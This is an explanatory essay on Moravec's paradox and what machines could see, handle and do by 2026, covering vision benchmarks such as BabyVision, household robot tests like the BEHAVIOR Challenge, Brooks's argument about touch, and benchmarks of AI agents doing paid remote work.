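Moravec's hardware forecast has proved very accurate. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers released in 2025, performs roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. It launched at $2,000, or about $1,000 in 1998 dollars, which is what Moravec thought a robot's brain would have to cost. The card reaches this speed only on work that divides into many similar calculations, and an arithmetic operation isn't quite the same as an instruction, but his estimate was too rough for these differences to matter much.

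Moravec's first robot forecast failed, and the reason must have been something other than a lack of computing power. He thought a lizard-like robot would need 5 billion instructions a second, which ordinary desktop computers could manage well before 2010. By 2010, robot vacuum cleaners were on sale, as he had expected, but nobody could buy a robot that dusted the shelves and took out the garbage.

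Moravec said that if robots had enough computing power to match the whole brain but still lacked some human or animal skill, this would count against his view, because brains must then have a fundamental ability that computers lack. By his own estimate, engineers can now begin to apply this test. But the test is less decisive than it sounds, because by Sandberg's highest estimate a home computer is still 100 times too slow. Failure could also have a more ordinary cause, such as too few examples to learn from.

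### Whether computing was the bottleneck

Moravec used the same idea to explain why AI had progressed so slowly. From 1960 to 1990 computers became vastly more powerful for the money, but AI researchers mostly bought cheaper machines rather than faster ones. A typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions a second in 1990. Chess was an exception, because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. Research robots in 1998 ran at about 500 million instructions a second, while Deep Blue had run at the equivalent of 3 trillion, 6,000 times as many. So chess programs may have got ahead of robots partly because people spent more on their computers.

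Strategic skill can also require a lot of computing. Deep Blue needed 3,000 times as much as Moravec assigned to the retina. The amount of computing a task needs depends on the level of performance and the method as well as the kind of skill.

The economist Robin Hanson questioned whether computing power had determined the pace of progress in AI. Moravec's evidence came from chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting. Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought progress there depended on faster computers. They had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much knowledge a program contained. Progress in the fields Moravec listed could therefore follow the speed of computers even if progress in the others did not.

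Moravec answered that most human knowledge is unconscious, and that using it takes enormous computing power and memory. When Hanson pressed him, he gave an example in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers achieve full AI in year 20. If the same budget paid for ten researchers with supercomputers, the hardware would be ready in year 14. But he thought ten people could not do enough trial and error in that time, so even by his account, faster machines were not enough.

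Another commentator, Włodzisław Duch, said that a machine needed the right structure as well as speed. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse, whose brain is 1,000 times smaller than a person's, could achieve human intelligence. Presumably it couldn't, but size isn't enough either, since an elephant has a bigger brain than a person.

The claim about computing is more convincing when it is limited to the senses. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec grants that it was plausible to think existing hardware was sufficient for reasoning, but calls this "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second. Yann LeCun, quoted by Gurevich and Blass, has made a related argument. He estimated that a large language model trains on about 20 trillion bytes of text, while about 1,000 trillion bytes have reached a four-year-old's visual cortex. The child has received 50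 times as much data, though much of it is repetitive, since successive glimpses of a wall look much the same. Children born blind also learn how the physical world works, so the number of bytes is a poor measure of what a learner needs.

### The tasks researchers leave out

Narayanan's main objection to Moravec's paradox is that nobody has tested it. A test would measure how hard each task in a sample is for people and for machines, then check whether the two are related. Researchers instead consider the tasks that interest them, and these come from only two of the four possible groups (easy or hard for people, combined with easy or hard for machines).

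Some tasks, such as playing football, are easy for people but hard for machines. They are interesting because people show that they can be done. Others, such as searching the web, are hard for people but easy for machines, and these are interesting because automating them is so useful. Programmers deal every day with tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring how bright a picture is or playing noughts and crosses, but people rarely write about them. Tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading an undeciphered script, attract little serious research because hardly anyone makes progress.

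Suppose there are 100 tasks, spread evenly over the four groups.

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | 25 | 25 |
| **Hard for people** | 25 | 25 |

Suppose 100 tasks are divided equally into four groups: easy for both people and machines, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for machines. The correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines is zero, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. If researchers forget the tasks that are easy for both and those that are hard for both, the remaining 50 fit the slogan that what is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa, with a correlation of −1. If they remember five tasks from each of those two groups, the correlation is still −0.67.

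The even spread is only an illustration. Narayanan hasn't sampled tasks either, so the true correlation could be positive, negative or zero. It would also depend on how someone divided up the tasks, since anyone can add many trivial ones to the list.

"Hard for machines" is ambiguous too, since it can mean hard to do perfectly or hard to do as well as a person. Narayanan includes NP-complete problems in this category. Computer scientists have strong reasons to think that no method for solving these problems is both fast and always right. Some timetabling problems are NP-complete, yet a computer will usually produce a better timetable than a person.

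Still, the objection shows that the usual examples can't support a general rule. It doesn't affect Moravec's narrower observation about what computers could and couldn't do in 1988, which doesn't depend on the neglected tasks. It is also compatible with Erdil's more cautious version, that difficulty for people "at best weakly correlates" with difficulty for machines.

### The paradox as a forecast

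Computer vision used to be a standard example of the paradox, but its performance rose dramatically around 2012 and 2013 thanks to deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on examples. Someone who relied on the paradox in 2011 would have expected recognising objects in photographs to remain difficult long after tasks that look harder had been solved. Narayanan adds that researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared. He attributes the delay to hardware, because deep learning needed graphics processors, which researchers had only recently begun to use for AI.

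This is a good counterexample to the rule for prediction, but it supports Moravec's claim about computing. He had said that progress in vision depended on faster computers, and that learning would replace hand-written programs as computers improved.

Moravec expected computers to acquire everyday skills eventually. In his 1998 paper he compared human abilities to a landscape and advancing computers to a flood. The water had already covered arithmetic in the lowlands and had reached chess in the foothills. Locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the peaks, which he expected the flood to cover within another half century.

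Computers have not matched human abilities in quite the order Moravec's map suggests. The map showed social interaction and hand-eye coordination as equally hard for computers, but language models could pass for people in typed conversation while robots were still much clumsier than people with their hands. Typed conversation is only part of social interaction, but it is a large part.

Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox does harm in two ways. It leads people to generalise from chess to open-ended tasks, and so to expect superhuman scientists and chief executives soon. It also leads them to feel reassured that robots will improve slowly, although a breakthrough could come as suddenly as it did in vision. He accepts that he may be wrong about reasoning, and that a breakthrough could come there too.

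Moravec's paradox accurately describes AI in its time, but it does not hold as a rule for prediction. The claim about computing is true in a weaker form. Human-level perception needed far more computing power than early researchers had, but computing power alone was not enough.

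## What machines can now see and do with their hands

Machines have gained some everyday skills faster than others. By 2026 they were good at naming the objects in a photograph and could drive taxis without a human driver, but they were still unreliable at housework.

### Naming objects and judging shapes

Language models that accept pictures do well at questions that depend on recognising something and knowing about it. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8 per cent on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures. It also cites an earlier finding that models could score 42.9 per cent without seeing the pictures, so knowledge may account for much of a high score.

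Chen, Xie and colleagues designed a test that requires almost no knowledge. Its 388 questions are about shape, position, number and pattern. In one, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the model must match each item to its bin. Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1 per cent. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, averaged 49.7 per cent, and GPT-5.2 came second with 34.4 per cent.

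| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the correct view of a solid object | 93.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Count copies of a pattern | 92.7% | 61.4% | 25.7% |
| Find the figure that differs | 87.5% | 56.3% | 9.4% |
| Continue a series of rotating patterns | 100% | 55.0% | 65.0% |
| Count stacked blocks | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Follow lines to their ends | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |

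Gemini was three times as accurate at counting copies of a pattern as at counting stacked blocks, where it had to allow for blocks hidden behind others.

Twenty children at each of the ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, all from one school, took a shorter version with 20 questions. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds but scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds, a difference of only four questions. Another test, *KidVis* (2026), compares 20 models with six- and seven-year-olds, but its human average of about 95 comes from just three children.

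Chen, Xie and colleagues think the models fail because they lose detail when they turn pictures into words. With the three bins, Gemini described one line's route step by step but switched to another line at a crossing, so it swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core. Words may not be the only obstacle, though, because models that answer by drawing also do badly. The best image generator got 18.3 per cent on an adapted version of the test and failed every maze, although scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable.

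Scores were far higher six months later, in July 2026, when Kimi (2026), the model brand of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, published BabyVision scores of 90.5 for Claude Fable 5, 88.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7 for its own Kimi K3. Unlike the January models, these could write and run Python programs, which can enlarge part of a picture or trace a line dot by dot. On ZeroBench, another visual test in the same table, Python raised Fable 5's score from 23 to 46, so tools may explain much of the rise on BabyVision too. Developers could also have trained for the test, since its makers, some of whom work at Moonshot, had created 1,400 practice questions the same way they created the test.

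With the help of software, the best models come close to adults on this test. It is less clear how well they see without it. On Moonshot's own test of elementary perception, none of the models in the table reached 60 per cent, though the table gives no human score. The difference matters for robots because they have no time to write a program when a cup is slipping from their grip.

### Driving and walking

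Driving is an everyday skill that machines now perform for the public. Even the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a severe critic of his industry's promises, writes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that people have come to expect human-level city driving from driverless taxis. A car is in some ways easier to control than a hand, because the computer sets only the steering, acceleration and braking, and the aim is to avoid touching anything. While people drive, their cars can also record most of the information a driving program needs.

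Driving shows how much evidence it can take to establish that a machine is reliable. Suppose that people have one fatal crash per 100 million miles on certain roads. A fleet of driverless cars that was just as safe would have about a 5 per cent chance of covering 300 million miles without a fatal crash. The fleet would therefore have to drive about that far without one before anyone could be 95 per cent confident that it was safer than people. Minor crashes are common enough to compare much sooner. A fair comparison also has to use the same roads and weather, and count the times when a remote operator stepped in.

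Robots have walked for decades. According to Brooks, Waseda University in Tokyo built a humanoid robot in the early 1970s after years of work on two-legged walking, and Honda unveiled its walking robot ASIMO in 2000. But Edwards (2025) reports in *Why iRobot’s founder won’t go within 10 feet of today’s walking robots* that Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-size walking robot for safety. Brooks has long experience of building robots, but he also has a commercial interest, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots.

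### From camera pictures to motor commands

A robot's policy is the program that chooses its next movements from what its sensors report. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which engineers make by taking a model that already connects pictures with words and training it further to control a robot. One widely used example comes from the company Physical Intelligence, which described it in *π0.5* (2025). Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, adapted this model for a robot with wheels, two arms and a simple gripper on each arm. Such a policy works roughly like this:

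1. Cameras on the robot's head and wrists each take a picture. The model divides each picture into 256 patches and turns every patch into a list of numbers.
2. The model does the same with each word, or part of a word, of an instruction such as "turn on the radio". Larchenko and colleagues replaced the words with a learned code for each task, because they knew all the tasks in advance.
3. The model also receives the positions of the robot's joints and grippers.
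4. A large network combines all these numbers, and can learn to link the instruction to the patches that show the radio.
5. A smaller network uses the result to produce the next 30 commands. In the version by Larchenko and colleagues, each command consists of 21 numbers, which control the base, torso, arms and grippers.
6. The robot carries out the commands at 30 a second, while new pictures allow the model to plan the next ones.

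The smaller network starts with random numbers and gradually turns them into commands, much as an image generator turns random dots into a picture. Suppose a human demonstrator set one joint to 0.4. In training, the computer picks a random number, say 1.0, and averages the two to get 0.7. The network receives 0.7 and learns to predict the difference between the random number and the demonstrator's, which is 0.6. When it later controls the robot, it starts from a random 1.0 and subtracts the predicted difference in small steps until it reaches 0.4.

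This method, called flow matching, can reproduce the different movements people demonstrated instead of averaging them. If half the demonstrators reached to the left of a vase and half to the right, the average movement would knock it over. Because the network starts from random numbers, it can reach left on some attempts and right on others.

The original model was trained mostly on pictures and text from the internet, which contains very few motor commands. People have to supply those by operating robots remotely. Larchenko and colleagues had 20,000 such demonstrations, 200 for each of 100 tasks. They added up to 1,950 hours, about as long as one person works in a year. Hardly any showed somebody recovering from a mistake, so the policy had little chance to learn what to do after dropping something.

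### Tests of housework

A company's video shows only that a robot succeeded once, usually at a task and in a room the company chose. Brooks says the rooms in recent videos from Figure, which makes humanoid robots, are much tidier than a real home. A company's own trials can give a success rate, but the company still chooses the tasks and decides what counts as success. In independent tests, outsiders make these choices. In RoboArena, for example, evaluators at different sites compare pairs of policies on real robots without knowing which is which, according to *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026).

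In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, every team attempts the same household tasks in simulated houses, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. An attempt is a full success if the robot meets every condition of the task within the time limit. Otherwise, it gets a partial score for the share of conditions it met. In 2025 the winning team achieved full success in 11 to 12 per cent of attempts, with an average score of 0.26, according to *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025). In 2026 the same team finished ninth, with full success in 27.3 per cent of attempts and an average score of 0.446.

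The team calculated its 2026 result itself, from ten attempts at each of the 100 tasks, because the organisers re-ran only the top entries. Eight teams did better than its 27.3 per cent. The two years' results aren't directly comparable, because the later contest had twice as many tasks and allowed less time for each. On the 50 tasks common to both, the average score of the team's learned policy rose from 0.260 to 0.371. Nobody controlled the robot during these attempts, but people had demonstrated every task 200 times, so the results are weak evidence of how a robot would do a job that nobody had shown it.

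For 14 of the tasks, Larchenko and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, a general language model, to control the robot. Astra wrote short programs to examine the scene, measure positions and set where a controller should move the grippers. It had first practised each task in other versions of the scene, where it could study human demonstrations and repeat a difficult step until it worked. Its weights didn't change, so it kept what it learned only in its notes and the conversation record. Its average score on the 14 tasks was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the learned policy.

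The comparison favours Astra somewhat, because the team chose tasks at which the policy was weak. Astra also had advantages it wouldn't have in a real kitchen. The simulation paused while Astra was computing, and a typical attempt took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the simulated events. Each attempt cost tens of dollars. The simulated depth camera located points to within about a thousandth of a millimetre, far more accurately than real depth cameras. This accuracy mattered because the gripper had missed objects by centimetres when the team estimated positions from the pictures alone.

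Results on real robots are more modest. In *RegHarness* (2026), a language model wrote programs for a real arm with one fixed camera. The arm put a ketchup bottle in a basket in 12 of 15 attempts, put a packet of cream cheese on a bowl in 9 of 15, and swapped two cubes in 7 of 15. Overall, it succeeded in 28 of 45 attempts, or 62 per cent, and these tasks are much simpler than clearing a table. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 48 to 75 per cent.

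### Brooks's argument about touch

Figure and Tesla plan to train humanoid robots largely on video of people doing everyday tasks. Tesla's workers wear five cameras while they fold T-shirts or pick things up. Brooks argues that this won't make robots good with their hands:

1. Computers learned to recognise speech, label pictures and write text only after engineers had prepared the data to keep what matters. For speech, they split the sound into bands of different pitch, using techniques developed for the telephone.
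2. People's skill with their hands depends on touch and on sensing force.
3. Video records neither, and nobody has a good way to record touch, store it and play it back.
4. So a machine that learns only from video will lack information it needs.

To support the second premise, he describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. Each fingertip normally has about 1,000 receptors that respond to light pressure.

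But she does light the match, which suggests that someone who already has the skill can often manage with much less touch, though more slowly and less reliably. The film doesn't show that a machine could learn without touch, because she could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, and she had handled objects with full feeling all her life.

The first premise relies on an analogy with past successes and exaggerates how much engineers must build into a program. Brooks emphasises that image-labelling programs used a structure modelled on the visual cortex of animals, which makes a program recognise a cat in the same way wherever it appears in the picture. The vision part of π0.5 mostly does without this structure and learns more from examples. But engineers still have to choose what to record, which is the more important part of Brooks's point, because learning can't recover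 information that the data don't contain.

The best reply is that many tasks don't need touch information. Brooks himself quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says a robot can fold towels without any feeling in its fingers, because a camera shows whether it has hold of the cloth and an error of 1 to 3 centimetres doesn't matter. Astra also had no touch or force sensors in the BEHAVIOR tasks. It used images and the position of the gripper's fingers to detect whether it was holding something. The objects were simulated and may be easier to grip than real ones, but some of the housework clearly didn't require touch.

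The reply doesn't cover tasks where the hand hides the object or where force matters. Holson has proposed 15 challenges for humanoid robots, all of which any eight-year-old can meet. They include hanging up a buttoned shirt with one sleeve inside out and wiping peanut butter off the robot's own hand. Video may show a robot what the result should look like, but not how hard to pull on the sleeve.

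Even if Brooks is right about video, robots could learn touch in other ways. He describes an MIT device that attaches a robot hand to a person's glove. The robot's fingers have touch sensors, and the person feels some of the forces on the robot's joints, so the device records touch along with movement. Brooks welcomes such work but thinks humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years from their first profitable use. That forecast depends on how fast the research goes, and his argument about video doesn't establish that speed.

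He also objects that most policies turn what the robot senses directly into its next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. The policy by Larchenko and colleagues addresses a small part of this objection. It estimates which stage of the task it has reached, such as opening the fridge, and uses that estimate to help choose its movements.

### What accounts for the remaining gap

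When a robot fails a task, letting a person control the same body can show whether the body or its control program is at fault. In BEHAVIOR, people did all 100 tasks with the simulated robot's two arms and simple grippers, so the body was good enough, and most of the 2025 policy's failures must have another cause. However, *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* notes that some tasks at which the policy always failed included a step so delicate that human operators also failed it often.

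Real hardware is a bigger obstacle, especially for delicate work. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry, so most robots still grip with two parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s. Better hardware may also stay expensive. In an article by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brooks says the price of robots might fall to a quarter of its current level but won't keep falling as the price of computing has, because there is a limit to how small a machine that lifts real loads can be.

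More data and training help. Larchenko and colleagues attribute their higher score on the 50 shared tasks to longer training, demonstrations of 50 further tasks, improvements to the model and bug fixes, but can't say how much each contributed. Because the demonstrations contained no mistakes, they also added examples of recovering from errors. These raised one policy's success at turning on a radio from about 50 per cent to between 60 and 75. Similar examples seemed to help with setting up a coffee station, but the improvement could have been due to chance. The benefit of the recovery examples shrank as the main policy received more training.

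Housework demands high reliability, so even small weaknesses matter. If a job has 20 steps and a robot succeeds at each one 95 per cent of the time, it will finish the whole job only 36 per cent of the time. If it detects each failure and gets one more try with the same chance of success, it will finish 95 per cent of the time. People constantly correct failures this way when they pick things up. A policy trained on few examples of recovery may keep repeating the same failed grasp, and some mistakes, such as dropping a glass, allow no second try.

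It is hardest to say how much of the gap is due to a lack of understanding. *RoboWits* (2026) tested policies on tasks that need some ingenuity. π0.5 succeeded in 74 per cent of attempts at a domino task but never rolled up a box. *RoboWits* distinguishes policies that try something hopeless, such as pushing an object that can't move, from those that choose the right object but get nowhere with it. It warns that this distinction doesn't reveal the cause, since a policy may try something hopeless because it lacks the motor skill for anything better. Astra's results are more informative, because it did much better than the learned policy with the same simulated body and no sense of touch. Some of that difference must have come from working out what to do and learning from its failures. Some of the rest probably came from precise depth measurements and a simulation that paused while Astra thought.

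The evidence suggests that robots fall short at fetching, carrying and putting things away mainly because they lack data, understanding and, above all, the ability to recover from mistakes. For buttoning a shirt or lighting a match, fingers and touch probably matter at least as much. Nobody can yet say how much each factor contributes, because the same person or program would have to attempt the same tasks with different hands, training and amounts of time.

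## Whether success at games carries over to practical work

Robots' difficulties with housework fit the division between strategic and everyday skill, but driverless taxis don't. Some strategic tasks, such as negotiating a lease, don't fit it either. Negotiation requires looking ahead, as chess does, yet no machine negotiates as well as Deep Blue played chess. Some other difference between tasks may better predict what machines can do.

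### Six other dividing lines

The most obvious alternative is to distinguish closed tasks, such as chess, from open ones, such as negotiating a lease. A negotiation has no fixed list of permitted moves, so a tenant may offer to repaint the flat in return for a lower rent, and two sensible people may disagree about whether the result was good.

Tasks also differ in how much the person doing them can observe. Both chess players see the whole position, but a poker player can't see the other players' cards. Roitblat adds that chess and Go involve no randomness, so each new position depends only on the players' choices.

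Tasks differ in how easily they can be practiced and how soon the results are known. AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, but a negotiator can't try 44 million offers on real landlords. A chess game has a result as soon as it ends, while a town may wait ten years to find out whether a new road reduced traffic.

Some tasks can be done entirely on a computer, while others involve physical objects. Tasks also differ in whether they tolerate rare errors. Few people mind if a program that recommends films is wrong one time in a hundred, but that error rate would be unacceptable for a pharmacist.

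These distinctions often separate easy tasks from hard ones in the same way. If a programmer can write down all the rules of a task, a computer can usually simulate it and score it immediately. Tasks that are easy by some distinctions and hard by others help show which distinction matters most.

### Eight hard cases

In the table, "yes" always means that a task should be easier for machines. The last column shows whether machines matched competent people by late 2026, and the bottom row counts how often each line predicted that result.

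| Task | Closed | All visible | Cheap practice | Quick score | Digital | Rare errors tolerable | Machines match people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poker | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Football | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Driving | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Folding clothes | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
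| Proving a theorem | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arguing a legal case | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Running a shop | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| **Correct predictions** | **6** | **6** | **7** | **6** | **6** | **4** | |

Several of these answers are debatable. Football counts as closed because its laws define a goal, though a referee still has to judge fouls. Folding one towel on a bare table would be nearly closed, and robots can do it, but folding a basket of mixed laundry would be much less so. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes autonomous vehicles as a notable exception to robots' struggles in unstructured surroundings, with large-scale use and promising early safety records.

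Machines succeed at poker even though they can't see their opponents' cards. In 2019 Pluribus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat professionals at six-player Texas hold 'em after practising against copies of itself.

Theorem proving suits machines when the statement is in a formal language, because a program can check any attempted proof and failed attempts do no harm. Anthropic claims in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalising a known proof means turning it into steps that a computer can check, which is a different task from discovering a proof.

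Legal work leaves much less room for error. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, on which a single material factual error, such as an invented citation, gives a piece of work a score of zero on the main measure. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passed at more than twice the rate of Fable 5.2, but both rates could still be low, such as 11 and 5 per cent. Nearly every model scored zero for law on another test, GDPx, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, though neither test involves arguing in front of a judge.

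The evidence about shops is weaker. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the writer told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments are planning. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. The preparation is impressive, but it will take months to find out whether enough customers buy the service for the business to work.

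Ease of practice predicts seven of the eight results, while tolerance of rare errors predicts four, no better than chance. The original division between strategic and everyday skill predicts five, if football, driving and folding count as everyday skills. A difference of one result means little by itself, because these eight awkward tasks are no fairer a sample than the examples Narayanan criticised in Moravec's paradox.

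A better reason to use ease of practice as the dividing line is that it explains where the other dividing lines fail. Hidden cards don't stop a poker program, because it can deal itself as many hands as it needs. Football is a closed game, but its laws don't specify how a ball comes off a shin, so a programmer who knows them all still can't accurately simulate a match. Some physical tasks also provide plenty of practice because they are repetitive. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate.

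Practice at driving is expensive, but companies paid for years of test driving on real roads. Costly practice therefore makes a task slow and expensive to automate, but not impossible. Learning from practice also requires a reliable way to score the results. A machine could write a million legal arguments overnight, but it would learn little from them by trial and reward unless somebody could grade them.

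### The first-step objection

Many people nevertheless took Deep Blue's victory as a sign that general intelligence was getting closer. They reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Chess is among the hardest things people do with their minds.
2. Every improvement in AI is a step along one path that ends in general intelligence, and harder tasks lie further along it.
3. So a machine that masters chess has gone a long way towards general intelligence.

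The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus rejected the second premise. He called it the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists it as the first of four fallacies about AI. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Climbing taller trees brings the monkey closer to the moon, but will never get it there. Hubert Dreyfus thought such claims overlooked the obstacle of common sense.

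The analogy shows that progress can lead to a dead end, but not how to recognise one in advance. One of Mitchell's examples is GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that was hailed as a step towards general intelligence. Language models have since expanded from text to pictures, software and the control of robots, and GPT-3's successors improved at many tasks at once. Better chess computers improved only at chess, so GPT-3 now looks much more like a real step than Deep Blue does. Language models could still stop short of general intelligence.

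Another of Mitchell's fallacies helps explain why people expect success at games to carry over to practical work. It is the assumption, which Moravec also attacked, that the same tasks are hard or easy for machines as for people. DeepMind's researchers described Go as among "the most challenging of domains", and Gary Marcus replied that charades is much harder for a machine, because it takes acting, language and an understanding of other minds.

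In 1976, Drew McDermott used the term "wishful mnemonics" for the habit of naming part of a program after the mental ability its author hopes it has. He suggested that a programmer who had named a routine "UNDERSTAND" rename it "G0034" and see whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood anything. Benchmarks with names like "reading comprehension" cause the same confusion, because a machine can beat people on one without being able to read as well as they do. The word "strategy" can mislead in the same way, since a chess program chooses among about 30 legal moves, while a shopkeeper's strategy may include deciding what kind of shop to run.

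Mitchell's fourth fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain, so that the body matters only for input and output. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) adds a fifth, that intelligence can be described apart from any particular creature's goals, limits and ways of learning. "Fallacy" seems too strong a word for these two, because both are open questions, and language models have learned a good deal about the physical world without bodies.

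Roitblat makes the related point that success at a task doesn't reveal the method. Suppose someone removes two opposite corners of a chessboard, which are the same colour, and asks whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the rest. One program tries every arrangement and finds that none works. Another works out that each domino must cover one square of each colour, while the board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Both programs give the right answer, but only the second can immediately handle a much larger board. To find out whether a skill will carry over, a tester has to change the task and check whether the program still succeeds.

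### Transfer by engineers and transfer by the system

The methods behind a chess program may be useful elsewhere, even if the program itself can only play chess. In 2022 DeepMind used a version of AlphaZero to find faster ways of multiplying matrices, grids of numbers that computers multiply constantly. Its researchers turned the problem into a one-player game. Each move subtracts a simple pattern from a three-dimensional block of numbers, and the game ends when only zeros are left. Each move corresponds to one multiplication, so a shorter game gives a faster method. For four-by-four grids, in a form of arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, the program found a method that needs 47 multiplications, two fewer than the best previously known method.

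This work on games led to real progress in mathematics, but the researchers had to apply it to the new problem themselves. They saw that the problem could be treated as a game, wrote its rules and trained a new network, without using the one that had mastered chess. This supports Roitblat's view that people do the hardest part by framing the problem, but it also counts against the monkey analogy, since work on board games did lead to progress in another field.

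If engineers can transfer the method behind a success at games, they are likely to master other tasks that they can restate as closed tasks a system can easily practise. The system may also manage tasks that nobody has restated for it if it can transfer its own skill.

Language models provide the best evidence of the second kind of transfer. Developers train them by trial and reward on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and hope the models will also improve at other tasks. In 2025 Bo Liu and colleagues had a small language model play a simplified form of poker against itself, and its scores on tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose. The same year, Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 models and found that most that had improved at mathematics improved little at other tasks. Training by trial and reward carried over to other tasks better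 than training on worked solutions.

Such gains may also come from abilities the model already had. When Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded a mathematics model at random, its scores still rose by most of the amount that correct rewards produced. Their model was from the Qwen family, as was the one that played poker. The poker result therefore doesn't establish that the model learned to reason by playing the game.

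In a more recent example, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 29.8 for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6 for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The article says Fable 5.2 improved even on tasks it was not explicitly trained for. If so, the model has carried over skills from other work, but the lack of explicit training does not rule out training on fairly similar tasks.

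Epoch AI has tested models on a video game and on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling with Slay the Spire, a strategy game, to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its base difficulty. Epoch also gave six models 11 tasks based on its staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models couldn't yet automate that work.

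### Paid work at a computer

The models did a fair amount of Epoch's work correctly. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, earning 65 per cent of the available marks on average. An article with good charts and a false conclusion might earn most of the marks and still be unusable, so this score isn't the share of jobs the models finished. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

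Hong and colleagues give two reasons, besides training aimed at the test, why ordinary benchmarks make models look more capable than this. Benchmark designers often choose tasks that are easy to mark, and they compare new models with older ones instead of with people.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, including architectural plans, product designs and data analysis. The professionals who did the work took a median of 11.5 hours and charged a median of $200. Each agent received the same brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects.

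Performance has since risen fast. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave Fable 5 a score of 15.8 per cent in July 2026. On 10 November, Fable 5.2 led with 41.3 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3 and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. The best result had gone from 6 projects to 99 in about a year. The Center for AI Safety says the score doubles every three months. That is roughly right so far, but it can't last, because two more doublings would take the score past 100 per cent.

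Better models account for only part of the rise. In the July tests, agents had up to 24 hours for each project and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the second accepted it or the budget ran out.

The agents do best at finding and organising data, writing reports, and working with sound and with images such as logos. They struggle most with projects whose many files must agree with each other, such as a 3D model of a house that has to be right from every side.

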